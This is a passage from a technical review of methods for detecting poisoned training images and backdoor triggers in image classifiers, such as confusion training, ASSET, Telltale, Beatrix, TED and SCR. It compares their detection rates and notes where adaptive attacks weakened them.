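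Poison-only attacks can also be designed to suppress latent separability. Qi and colleagues built two such attacks, with silhouette scores of 0.107 and 0.086. Before filtering, the attacks had ASRs of 76.5% and 97.5%. SPECTRE found 6.9% of the poison from one and none from the other. A backdoor can therefore work without leaving a latent group that these filters can find.

But the suppression depended on the model. In the benchmark, with the much larger ResNet-18, SPECTRE found 90.2% and 77.8% of the poison from the same two attacks on CIFAR-10. The defender chooses the trial model, so they partly control this. A larger network did not guarantee detection, since SPECTRE still found none of the poison from either attack on road signs. Even with ResNet-20, Qi and colleagues could see some difference between the groups when they used the true list of poisoned images to draw a boundary. They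 leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove that difference entirely.

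## Detectors that intervene in training or record it

An attacker who only supplies data cannot respond to what the defender does with it. The defender can relabel images, add new ones or train a model that would be useless as a classifier. Qi and colleagues call this the defender's "home field" advantage. They argue that older filters don't use it, because they train a model in the ordinary way and rely on the poisoned images standing out. Qi and colleagues' confusion training and Pan and colleagues' ASSET both train a model specifically to respond differently to poisoned and clean images. A later detector, Telltale, trains the model normally but records how the loss on each image changes during training.

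### Confusion training

Confusion training tries to destroy what a model has learned about objects while preserving what it has learned about the trigger. The defender starts with a model trained on the suspect data, then continues training it on two batches at once. One batch comes from the suspect data and keeps its labels. The other comes from a clean reference set, and the defender gives each image in it a random wrong label. The combined loss is

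L_ct = [L(F(x), y) + (λ − 1) L(F(x′), y*)] / λ

where x and y are the suspect images and their labels, x′ are the clean reference images and y* are the random wrong labels. Qi and colleagues set λ to 20, so the wrong labels carry 95% of the weight.

Suppose the suspect data contains ordinary photographs of planes and patched photographs of dogs that the attacker has labelled "aeroplane". Plane shapes appear with the label "aeroplane" in the suspect batches, which have 5% of the weight. In the other batches they appear with the nine wrong labels, which share the remaining 95%, or about 10.6% each. If the model can use only the shape, its loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match these shares. The model then gives "aeroplane" a lower probability than any other class, so its prediction for an ordinary plane disagrees with the label.

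The patch appears only in the suspect data, always with the label "aeroplane", and no wrong label contradicts it, so the model still classifies the patched dogs as aeroplanes. The defender flags every image whose label the model still predicts. The defender would flag a correctly labelled aeroplane with the patch for the same reason, so correct labels alone don't protect the attack.

The method only works if the model can't memorise individual images. If the wrong labels were fixed, a large network could memorise both the mislabelled images and the suspect ones, and every suspect image would then match its label, so the defender draws new wrong labels at every step. Qi and colleagues also prove that the method works for a simple linear classifier with two classes when the trigger has features that neither class uses. They don't extend the proof to deep networks.

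The defender runs the process six times. After each of the first five rounds, the defender ranks all the suspect images by loss and keeps those with the lowest loss for the next round. The share kept is 1/2 at first, then 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100. On CIFAR-10, the last round starts with 500 images. If 150 poisoned images are kept each time, they rise from 0.3% of the training data to 30%, so the model learns the trigger more strongly and the objects less well.

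The defender then runs the final model on the whole dataset. To limit false alarms, the defender flags images only in classes where the images whose predictions match their labels form a distinct group from the rest in the latent representation. Confusion training therefore still uses latent separability, but it trains the model to produce that separability.

### Results on varied triggers and correct labels

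Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on the same poisoned datasets as the older filters. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with their usual clean reference set of 2,000 images and with a smaller set of 250. Each detection result is the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, both in per cent.

| Attack | 2,000 clean images | ASR after filtering and retraining | 250 clean images |
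|---|---|---|---|
| **Input-aware** | 99.8 / 1.4 | 3.7% | 96.2 / 15.8 |
| **ISSBA** | 100 / 0.7 | 0.6% | 99.8 / 5.4 |
| **WaNet** | 96.5 / 0.3 | 1.0% | 95.6 / 10.8 |
| **Label-consistent** | 100 / 0.7 | 0.9% | 100 / 13.7 |
| **SIG** | 100 / 0.3 | 0.1% | 100 / 2.0 |

Like the earlier tests, the input-aware test may have lacked cross-trigger images, which weakens its result. On road signs, confusion training found 99.6% of WaNet's poisoned images, while Activation Clustering and SPECTRE had found none.

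It found at least 94% of the samples poisoned by the two attacks that Qi and colleagues had designed to suppress latent separability, on both CIFAR-10 and road signs. This is good evidence for intervening in training, because the separation that these attacks suppress in an ordinary model reappeared in a model trained to expose it.

Confusion training was somewhat weaker when the backdoor depended on the image's content or left few artefacts. In one test, triggered images from each class were labelled as the next class, so the model had to classify the object correctly to output the attacker's label. The method detected 86.6% of the poisoned images in that test, and 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the whole image. After retraining, the attacks succeeded 5.7% and 7.2% of the time, so the missed images did little harm.

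The choice of trial model mattered more. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 often failed, even after Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each. They attribute the failures to difficulty in training, because VGG-16 lacks the shortcut connections that help signals pass between layers and DenseNet-121 is very deep.

This need not limit the final model. Qi and colleagues used ResNet-18 to filter 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained a much larger transformer on the remaining images. The transformer reached about 81% accuracy, with an ASR of zero for each of three fixed triggers.

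### ASSET: lowering and raising a loss

In the simplest form of ASSET, which doesn't use random labels, the defender repeatedly lowers a loss on clean reference images and raises it on suspect ones. Most suspect images are clean and resemble the reference images, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. For poisoned images, no comparable decrease offsets the increase, so they should end with a higher loss.

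For the reference images, Pan and colleagues use the variance of the model's scores:

L_var = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²

Here fᵢ(x) is the model's score for class i before conversion to a probability, f̄(x) is the average score across classes, and k is the number of classes. Lowering this loss makes the scores more equal. The loss requires no labels, so the defender can also use it to look for poison in unlabelled data. When the suspect data has labels, Pan and colleagues raise the ordinary classification loss instead, because that separates the images faster. A clean image in a ten-class dataset should end with a loss near ln 10, or about 2.3, the value for ten equal probabilities.

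The simple version works poorly when few images are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only about one in 16 batches of 128 images contains a poisoned image, so raising the average loss mostly affects clean images. It also works poorly against backdoors that take a long time to learn, because during long training a large network can memorise which images belong to which set and give every suspect image a high loss.

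Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner loop that selects likely poison from each suspect batch. They run the images through an ordinary backdoored model and pass its outputs to a small network, whose 128 hidden neurons give it little capacity to memorise. They train this network to output 0 for reference images and 1 for suspect images. Because clean images occur in both groups, its outputs for them remain uncertain, while its outputs for poisoned images should be close to 1. The outer loop then raises the loss only on the selected images.

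With BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, the outer loop alone detected 39.0% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean ones. Adding the inner loop raised detection to 99.5% and reduced false positives to 5.2%. At a 20% poisoning rate, the outer loop alone detected 96.6% of the poisoned images.

Each loop needs its own threshold. The inner loop uses adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far a value lies from the bulk of its batch. It selects images that score at least 2, so the number selected varies with the batch. In this loop, missing some poisoned images matters less than including too many clean ones.

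The outer threshold has to catch nearly all the poison. To set it, ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, fits one bell curve to the rest and flags images whose losses are extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender doesn't need to estimate the poisoning rate, but less than half of the dataset must be poisoned. Fitting two bell curves to the losses can fail when poison is rare, because both curves may describe clean images, much as k-means can split a clean group in half.

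### The 56 attack settings

Pan and colleagues evaluated detectors in 56 attack settings covering three ways of training a model. They ran seven attacks on classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and varied the amount of poison in further tests. For self-supervised learning, they combined three attacks, four training algorithms and two datasets into 24 settings. Another eight settings involved fine-tuning existing models.

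ASSET found between 88.6% and 98.8% of the poisoned samples in the 24 self-supervised settings. Confusion training cannot be used there because the data has no labels to randomise. In the eight fine-tuning settings, ASSET found at least 90.8% of the poisoned samples, while confusion training found between 0% and 98.7%.

The table shows the seven attacks on classifiers trained from scratch, again with true and false positive rates in per cent.

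| Attack and poisoning rate | ASSET | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|
| **BadNets, 5%** | 99.5 / 0.6 | 99.0 / 3.7 |
| **Blended, 5%** | 100 / 0 | 98.1 / 4.5 |
| **WaNet, 10%** | 90.7 / 8.1 | 95.8 / 2.6 |
| **ISSBA, 1%** | 95.6 / 0.4 | 96.6 / 4.4 |
| **Label-consistent, 1%** | 96.2 / 0.8 | 100 / 9.0 |
| **Sleeper Agent, 1%** | 96.6 / 0.4 | 95.2 / 5.4 |
| **Narcissus, 0.05%** | 92.0 / 0.3 | 0 / 5.5 |

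ASSET's average true positive rate was 95.8%, compared with 83.5% for confusion training, but without the Narcissus attack, the averages were 96.4% for ASSET and 97.5% for confusion training. ASSET still usually discarded fewer clean images on the other attacks. Confusion training had only 1,000 reference images in this comparison, half its usual number, which may have raised its false positive rate.

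Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET against an attacker who knew everything about it and added noise to the poisoned images to evade it. ASSET then found only 36.0% of the Narcissus images, but the noise also damaged the trigger, and the ASR was only 25.3% even without filtering. BadNets was more successful, with an ASR of 58.3% after filtering. When the attacker didn't know which architectures the defender used, ASSET found at least 83.4% of the poison from every attack, although in one case it also flagged 47.1% of the clean images.

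### Why Narcissus defeated confusion training

ASSET flagged 23 of the 25 Narcissus images, along with about 170 clean ones. Retraining without them cut the ASR from 99.7% to 9.7%. Pan and colleagues say that every earlier detector they tried failed on this attack. The best of them, Beatrix, which examines correlations between activations, found only three images.

Confusion training relies on the clean reference images lacking the trigger's features. A patch meets this condition, but Pan and colleagues describe the Narcissus trigger as entangled with the target class's features. If the target is "bird", confusion training gives clean birds wrong labels until bird features lower the model's score for "bird". A trigger that activates the same features will also lower that score, so the model's prediction for the poisoned image stops matching its label. The proof by Qi and colleagues excludes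 this case by assuming that the trigger has separate features.

ASSET needs only a detectable difference between poisoned and clean images, even if the trigger resembles the class. Pan and colleagues argue that such a difference must exist because the poisoned images do not occur naturally. By a known theorem in statistics, some rule can perfectly separate two distributions that never produce the same image, but a network may not learn that rule from 1,000 clean images and 25 poisoned ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Gao and colleagues, who developed Telltale, repeated the test and found that ASSET detected 90.7% of the Narcissus images.

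Entanglement may not defeat confusion training when there are more poisoned images. *SAGE* (2026), which introduces a method for cleaning data using verified examples, tested Narcissus with 500 poisoned images instead of 25. Confusion training left a lower ASR than SAGE's own method, which left 13.1%, but it also reduced clean accuracy more, so it may have succeeded partly by discarding many clean images.

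### Telltale: recording the loss over time

Telltale leaves the training procedure unchanged. Gao and colleagues record each image's loss after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and look for unusual loss curves.

An image's training loss doesn't reliably show whether it is poisoned. Poisoned images had a lower loss than clean ones throughout training when the attack used an ordinary patch. Their loss was often higher when the patch worked only on images from one source class, and always higher with Narcissus. A rule that flags images with an unusually low loss would therefore catch the first attack but miss the other two.

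Telltale compares the shapes of the curves in four steps:

1. It discards the part of each curve recorded before the model's loss on validation data levels off. In the BadNets test, this left epochs 93 to 120.
2. A network designed for sequences, called an LSTM encoder, compresses the rest of the curve into a shorter list of numbers.
3. A Fourier transform describes this list as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).
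4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups images that have enough close neighbours. It does not need to know the number of groups in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset in one piece.

Discarding the early epochs raised detection of Narcissus from 84.0% to 96.0% and cut the false positive rate from 4.3% to 0.6%. In a separate test with a dirty-label attack, removing the Fourier transform lowered detection to 83.3% and raised the false positive rate to 40.1%. It is less clear why the transform helps, because by itself it only rescales the distances between curves. Treating amplitude and phase as separate measurements does change the curves' relative distances, but some of the gain could also come from a scale that better suits DBSCAN's fixed radius.

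Telltale assumes that poisoned images still have distinctive loss curves after the model has mostly finished learning. In tests on CIFAR-10, this held for several kinds of trigger:

| Attack and poisoning rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| **BadNets, 1%** | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| **Blended, 1%** | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| **ISSBA, 1%** | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| **WaNet, 5%** | 97.3% | 0.22% |
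| **Narcissus, 0.05%** | 96.0% | 0.61% |

The ISSBA and WaNet results show that Telltale can detect triggers whose pixel changes vary from image to image. Gao and colleagues did not test the input-aware attack, and Narcissus was the only clean-label attack they tested. Telltale missed 67 WaNet images and 14 ISSBA images, and the model assigned about 60% of these to classes other than the target. Gao and colleagues conclude that those images had no backdoor effect. This is plausible, but an image could still influence training even if the model does not assign it to the target class.

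Detectors that record training can still miss poisoned images. PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector designed for clean-label attacks, tracks how each image influences sensitive model parameters. Yang and colleagues tested it against 20 images poisoned with their Checkerboard trigger. The clean images' scores varied so much that the poisoned images did not stand out, and PoisonSpot missed most of them while flagging many clean images.

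### Clean data, computing cost and poisoning rate

Telltale needs no clean reference set. Pan and colleagues write that confusion training needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images. But Qi and colleagues generated the labels with the suspect model, and they also ran the method with 250 images. The smaller set mainly led to more false alarms. In their 2026 comparison of filters, Yang and colleagues gave confusion training 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10.

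ASSET normally uses 1,000 unlabelled reference images. Ten were enough to find at least 98% of the poison from BadNets and Blended at a poisoning rate of 5%, but the reference images must be clean. Detection of BadNets fell from 99.5% to 85.4% when one of the 1,000 carried the trigger, and to 0.2% when ten did. This makes sense because ASSET then lowers the loss on the feature it is meant to expose.

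The reference images must also resemble the suspect data. ASSET still found 98.6% of the BadNets-poisoned images in CIFAR-10 when its reference images came from CIFAR-100, but when they were road signs, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

Confusion training took Qi and colleagues 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, about twice as long as Spectral Signatures, which spends most of its time on ordinary training. Pan and colleagues measured 105 minutes for confusion training, 60 for ASSET and 30 for ordinary training alone. Telltale adds its analysis to one ordinary training run, but that run may have to be long. Gao and colleagues used 120 epochs for most CIFAR-10 attacks and 400 for Narcissus, with four images per batch. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to decide whether to use the longer run every time.

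Pan and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. The table shows how many poisoned images remained in CIFAR-10 after filtering.

| Poisoned images | BadNets, confusion training | BadNets, ASSET | Blended, confusion training | Blended, ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **500** | 0 | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| **2,500** | 20 | 13 | 33 | 0 |
| **10,000** | 16 | 7 | 3,659 | 13 |
| **25,000** | 25,000 | 4 | 25,000 | 8 |

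Confusion training failed completely when half the dataset was poisoned, perhaps because its fixed settings suit lower rates. Few data contributors could poison that much, so its results at lower rates matter more. Gao and colleagues describe Telltale as independent of the poisoning rate, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 only at rates up to 5%.

The opposite case, a dataset with no poison, is probably much more common. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Gao and colleagues measured false positive rates of 37.0% for ASSET, 6.6% for confusion training and 1.2% for Telltale. Qi and colleagues had measured 2.2% for confusion training, using more reference images than Pan and colleagues did. At the 37.0% rate, ASSET would discard about 18,500 good images and might lead the defender to accuse an honest contributor. One likely reason for the high rate is that ASSET's inner loop still selects the most unusual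 images in each batch, and the outer loop then raises their loss even though they are clean.

Uneven class sizes can cause similar trouble. In a test with handwritten digits, *RPP* made nine of the ten classes a tenth the size of the remaining one. ASSET found 97.5% of the BadNets images but also flagged 53.1% of the clean ones. When the nine classes were 200 times smaller, it flagged nothing.

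## Detectors that examine a trained model more finely

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures depend on where images lie in one layer of a network. A poisoned image can lie close to clean ones in that layer but still differ from them in which features occur together, or in how its representation changed through the earlier layers. Several newer detectors measure such differences without altering how the model trains. Beatrix and TED mainly screen inputs to a trained model, while FLARE, AGPD, PSBD and SCR filter training data.

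### Beatrix: which features occur together

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, record how the feature maps in a layer combine. If v is a table with one row per map and one column per position in the map, its Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

Each entry of G is the sum of the position-by-position products of two maps, so it is large when two features are active in the same places. Suppose a layer has two maps with two positions each. In a clean image both maps are (2, 0), and their entry in G is 4. In a poisoned image one map is (2, 0) and the other is (0, 2), so the entry is 0. The average activation of each map is the same in both images, so a detector that compared only averages would miss the change.

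Beatrix also uses higher-order versions of the matrix:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The powers apply to each number separately, and a higher p gives more weight to the strongest activations. Most of the experiments use every order from 1 to 4, because adding higher orders barely changed the false positive rate.

To judge a new image, the defender takes the class that the model predicts and looks at clean images of that class. For each entry of the matrices, the defender finds the median across the clean images and the median distance from it (MAD). Values within 10 MADs of the median count as normal and contribute nothing. A value s outside the range contributes

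(min − s) / min if it is too low, or (s − max) / max if it is too high

If an entry has a median of 50 and a MAD of 2, its normal range is 30 to 70, and a value of 84 contributes 0.2. The image's deviation is the average contribution over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of clean images fall below it.

Ma and colleagues tested this with 30 clean images per class. Half of the test inputs carried triggers. The table gives the true positive rate, then the share of flagged inputs that carried a trigger, both in per cent.

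| Detector | Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | Input-aware, road signs | ISSBA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **STRIP** | 20.9 / 43.9 | 23.0 / 41.9 | 17.5 / 41.9 |
| **SentiNet** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **SCAn** | 28.6 / 39.1 | 83.3 / 68.7 | 45.8 / 79.2 |
| **Beatrix** | 99.0 / 95.4 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 98.5 / 99.0 |

These input-aware models had trained on cross-trigger images, and they correctly classified 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images that carried another image's trigger. That makes the evaluation by Ma and colleagues a better test of non-reusable triggers than the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, which may have left cross-trigger images out. STRIP and SCAn did far worse in this evaluation than in the benchmark. This is consistent with the benchmark having omitted those images but doesn't prove it, because Ma and colleagues screened inputs one at a time while Qi and colleagues filtered a whole training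 set.

Beatrix can also look for the target class by comparing the images it flagged in a class with those it did not. It uses a kernel two-sample test, which measures how much two distributions differ without assuming a shape for either. Across ten input-aware CIFAR-10 models, each with a different target, it identified all ten target classes and wrongly flagged two clean ones. When Ma and colleagues replaced the kernel test with a distance that assumes bell-shaped distributions, it identified only one of the ten. The poison did leave a trace in these models, but not in the form that SCAn assumes.

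An attacker who controls training and knows about Beatrix can weaken it. Ma and colleagues added a loss that pulled the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of clean images in the target class. At a moderate setting on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 94.6% and clean accuracy was 89.8%, about three points lower than at the weakest setting. Beatrix caught only 51.7% of triggered images at a 1% false positive rate. A stronger setting cut the detection rate to 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, a drop that a customer would probably notice.

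### TED: following an image through the layers

Beatrix assumes that a working trigger will disturb the Gram matrix more than other images do. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an attack called SSDT (Source-Specific and Dynamic-Triggers) to break this assumption. It combines the input-aware attack with TaCT, so a trigger works only on the image it was made for, and only if that image belongs to one chosen source class. The attacker also trains the model on correctly labelled images that carry a trigger made for another image, and on correctly labelled images from other classes that carry their own triggers.

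On CIFAR-10, SSDT succeeded on 98.4% of triggered images from the source class. Beatrix flagged 90.0% of triggered source-class images, but also 46.7% of triggered images from other classes, which the model usually classified correctly. Mo and colleagues count those as false positives. A defender might not mind them much, since honest users have no reason to submit images with triggers.

Mo and colleagues' own detector, TED, does not need any single layer to separate clean and poisoned images. The defender keeps a collection of clean images from every class. For a new image, the defender sorts the whole collection by distance at each layer and records the rank of the nearest image from the predicted class. With N layers, this gives a list of ranks

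[K₁, K₂, …, K_N]

A photograph of a dog may contain a trigger that makes the model predict "aeroplane". In an early layer, its shapes and textures may place it among dogs and cats, so that the nearest aeroplane is only the 60th closest image. By the last layer, the nearest aeroplane may be the closest image. A real aeroplane usually has other aeroplanes nearby in every layer. These ranks are easier to compare between layers than distances are, because the layers have different numbers of dimensions.

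The defender then fits principal component analysis (PCA) to the lists from clean images. PCA finds the main ways the lists vary, and TED flags an image whose list does not fit them. The defender chooses what share of the clean lists to reject, so TED rejects roughly that share of ordinary inputs even when the model has no backdoor.

TED caught every working SSDT trigger on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and road signs, with false positive rates of at most 5.5%. It did slightly worse than Beatrix on the ordinary input-aware attack, catching 91.6% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on road signs. Following the path through the network therefore helped most when the attacker had also tied the backdoor to a source class.

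Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't directly train a model to give triggered images the same lists of ranks as clean ones. Mo and colleagues tried three substitute losses, including one that forced triggered images to match the target class in the first few layers. TED still detected all the triggered images, though these experiments used only handwritten digits. Relabelling some of the source class as the target class worked better for the attacker. Detection began to fall once the relabelled share passed 20%. At 50%, detection was no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%.

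TED relies on a conflict between an image's early features and its predicted class. This suits a run-time detector, because an attacker normally puts the trigger on an image from another class, but it is less promising for filtering clean-label poisons from training data. A poisoned bird image labelled "bird" belongs with other birds in the early layers, so its ranks may look normal in every layer. The label-consistent attack might be an exception, since its adversarial noise adds features of other classes. Neither TED's experiments nor those of its successor include a clean-label attack.

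### TED++: limiting how far a neighbour can be

Ranks also don't show how far an activation is from the clean images. An activation may be far from all of them, but TED still gives it the best possible rank if the nearest one is an aeroplane. This is more likely when the defender has only a few clean images. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a maximum distance for each layer.

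They picture the clean images of a class as lying along a thin surface in the space of activations, with a "tube" around it that allows for normal variation. To estimate the tube's radius τ, the defender takes the half of each class's clean images that lie closest to the input, measures the distances between them, and uses the largest distance found in any class. If V is the whole clean collection, the rank at a layer becomes

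R(x) = |V| if the nearest clean image of the predicted class is more than τ away

R(x) = the ordinary rank otherwise

Suppose the defender has five clean images for each of ten classes, and τ is 4. A triggered image whose closest neighbour is an aeroplane 12 units away would get the best rank under TED but rank 50, the worst, under TED++.

Le and colleagues compared the two detectors on nine attacks using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned image higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

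| Clean images per class | TED, input-aware | TED++, input-aware | TED, nine attacks | TED++, nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0.899 | 0.996 | 0.870 | 0.992 |
| **5** | 0.815 | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| **2** | 0.613 | 0.981 | 0.692 | 0.946 |

The distance limit helped most when clean images were scarce, as expected, but it did not help against every attack. With five images per class, TED scored 0.992 on Blended and 0.965 on WaNet, while TED++ scored 0.921 and 0.917. On Tiny ImageNet, TED++ averaged 0.892 over four attacks and scored only 0.792 on SSDT.

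Le and colleagues' experiments show that the paths of poisoned and clean inputs differed enough in these nine attacks, but they don't establish the paper's claim that the paths always differ. TED++ also needs at least two clean images per class. When 40% of the classes in CIFAR-10 had none, substituting the most likely available class kept the average at 0.880.

### Many layers, gradients and dropout

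*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also uses every hidden layer, but it filters training data and needs no clean images. For each feature map, it uses the mean and variance stored in the network's normalisation layers to judge how unlikely each activation is, and keeps the least likely one. It compresses each image's list of these activations and clusters the whole dataset at once, dropping the last layers one by one until clean images from different classes form a single stable group. It then splits the dataset in two and flags the group that stays intact over the wider range of densities. It assumes that poisoned images form one tight group because they share trigger features. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FLARE found 100% of the input-aware poison and 99.98% of ISSBA's, with almost no false positives. It did nearly as well when each class had a different target. It also found all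 the label-consistent poison, but that test was much easier than a realistic clean-label attack. The poison made up 10% of CIFAR-10, which is as many images as the whole target class, and the poisoned model's clean accuracy was 84.2%, against 94.2% for a clean model. Hou and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that separation may weaken when poison is scarce, and FLARE missed most of the poison in many of the lower-rate tests that Yang and colleagues ran for *SCR*.

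*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces AGPD, which measures which changes in a layer's activations would raise the score of an image's label. These sensitivities, averaged over each feature map, form the image's activation gradient. The gradients point in similar directions within a clean class but spread out in the target class, because the network reaches the target label from trigger features in some images and from ordinary content in others. In each class, the defender starts from a clean image, finds the image whose gradient points furthest away from that image's gradient, and measures how differently the class's gradients align with those two directions. The defender treats a class with an unusually large spread as a target class and repeatedly removes images whose gradients lie far from the clean image's.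 AGPD needs at least one trusted image per class, and it assumes that most classes are clean and that poison noticeably widens the spread. The spread can reveal an attack on one dataset and fail to reveal it on another. In Yang and colleagues' tests with 5% poison, AGPD found 98.4% of ISSBA's poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

PSBD, a 2025 detector, applies dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's activations, and identifies suspicious images by how their predictions shift. It relies on predictions from a trigger responding to dropout differently from predictions based on an image's content. Correct labels may weaken this difference, because the content still supports the prediction if the trigger's signal disappears. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, PSBD found every ISSBA image but only 2.6% of SIG's poison and 0.2% of BAAT's.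 It found 95.8% of the label-consistent poison, but in that attack the attacker had damaged the content to make the model rely on the trigger. PSBD also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 images on average.

### SCR: subtracting what clean images can explain

Clean images of the same class can differ from each other much more than a trigger changes an image. SCAn and SPECTRE correct for this with an estimate of how a whole population varies. Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR) instead estimates the features each image would have without poison, which Yang and colleagues do by mixing the features of clean images with the same label.

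The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and extracts features from one of its late layers. Let h be the features of a suspect image, and h₁, h₂ and so on those of the clean reference images in its labelled class. SCR looks for the weights α that

minimise ‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1

The λ term discourages the mixture from relying on very few references. The image's remainder, or residual, is what the best mixture fails to reproduce:

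r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal feature varies naturally among birds and the vertical feature responds to the trigger. The clean references are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and λ is zero.

| Image labelled "bird" | Features | Best mixture | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary clean bird** | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| **Poisoned image A** | (8, 2) | (8, 0) | (0, 2) |
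| **Poisoned image B** | (1, 2.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2.1) |
| **Unusual clean bird** | (13, 0) | (10, 0) | (3, 0) |

The two poisoned images start about 7 units apart, but their remainders are nearly identical. Subtracting the class average, (5, 0), would have left them at (3, 2) and (−4, 2.1), with the natural variation still in place.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, which keeps the mixture within the range of the references. Without those limits, a third reference at (5, 0.1) would let the mixture reproduce poisoned image A exactly, as 20 times that reference minus 9.2 times the reference at (10, 0). SCR would then subtract the trigger along with the bird.

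The unusual clean bird has the largest remainder in the table, so size is a poor guide to poisoning. SCR looks for a shift that many images share. It describes the remainders in each class c as a mixture of two groups:

p(r | c) = (1 − π) N(r; 0, I) + π N(r; u, I)

Here N is a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. The group centred on zero represents clean images, and the group centred on u represents possible poison. π is the second group's share of the class. An iterative procedure like SCAn's estimates u and π. In the example, u would be close to (0, 2).

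Clean classes can have accidental shifts as well, so SCR compares the classes before removing anything. With d features, the strength of a class's shift is

U = ‖u‖ / √d

SCR scores each class by subtracting the median strength across the classes from that class's strength, then dividing by the median distance from that median. It examines a class further only if the score exceeds 10. The bird class's shift of (0, 2) has a strength of 2/√2, or about 1.41. If the median strength were 0.2 and the median distance were 0.1, the bird class would score about 12, so SCR would examine it further.

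Within such a class, each image receives a directional score:

s = (u · r) / ‖u‖

This measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of the shared shift. The poisoned images score 2 and 2.1, the ordinary bird scores 0.2 and the unusual bird scores 0. SCR then needs a cutoff, which it takes from the clean references. It rebuilds each reference from the others in its class and calculates their scores in the same way. If m references have an average score s̄ and a standard deviation σ, the cutoff is

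τ = s̄ + t σ √(1 + 1/m)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small number of references. With 30 references, an average of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the cutoff is about 0.85. SCR would flag both poisoned images and keep both clean ones, without knowing how many images the attacker had poisoned.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images from each attack, including attacks whose triggers vary between images and clean-label attacks. The case they examined most closely was BAAT on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned. Clean and poisoned images overlapped in the original features but separated more clearly in the remainders, and only the attacked class passed the screen. The edits differed in their pixels and kept every label correct, but they still moved the features in a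 common direction.

### What each part of SCR contributes

Yang and colleagues replaced parts of SCR one at a time. The table gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate, in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full SCR** | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| **Subtract the class average** | 90.5 / 0.6 | 77.5 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 0.0 |
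| **Subtract the nearest reference** | 18.1 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Subtract the average of the five nearest** | 80.1 / 0.4 | 88.4 / 0.0 | 65.6 / 0.0 |
| **No class screening** | 99.8 / 47.1 | 99.9 / 56.2 | 99.8 / 63.0 |
| **Score by the remainder's size** | 70.2 / 0.7 | 16.0 / 0.0 | 25.5 / 0.0 |

Without class screening, SCR still found the poison but also flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images. Yang and colleagues explain that the procedure fits the direction u to the images under inspection, so it can pick up accidental patterns in a clean class. Those images then score higher along u than the references, which were not used to fit it.

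Scoring images only by the size of their remainders cut the true positive rate to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Some clean images, such as the unusual bird, also have large remainders, so a cutoff high enough to avoid flagging them misses many of the poisoned images.

The simpler ways of rebuilding an image seem to fail mainly at the screening stage. On Tiny ImageNet, subtracting the class average gave a true positive rate of 44.4%, which would result if SCR found all the poison in four of nine equally weighted attacks and none in the other five. Natural variation left in the remainders could make every class appear shifted, so the poisoned class would no longer stand out.

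Screening also concentrates false positives in the classes it flags. SCR's 2.0% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 amounts to nearly 1,000 clean images. If only the target class was flagged, SCR discarded almost a fifth of that class's clean images. After retraining, the model's average accuracy on the target class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images. On unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, the screen flagged no classes, so SCR removed nothing.

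SCR needs more trusted data than the term "small reference set" suggests. Detection levelled off at around 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. With too few references, the mixtures can't cover a class's natural variation, and the cutoff becomes unreliable.

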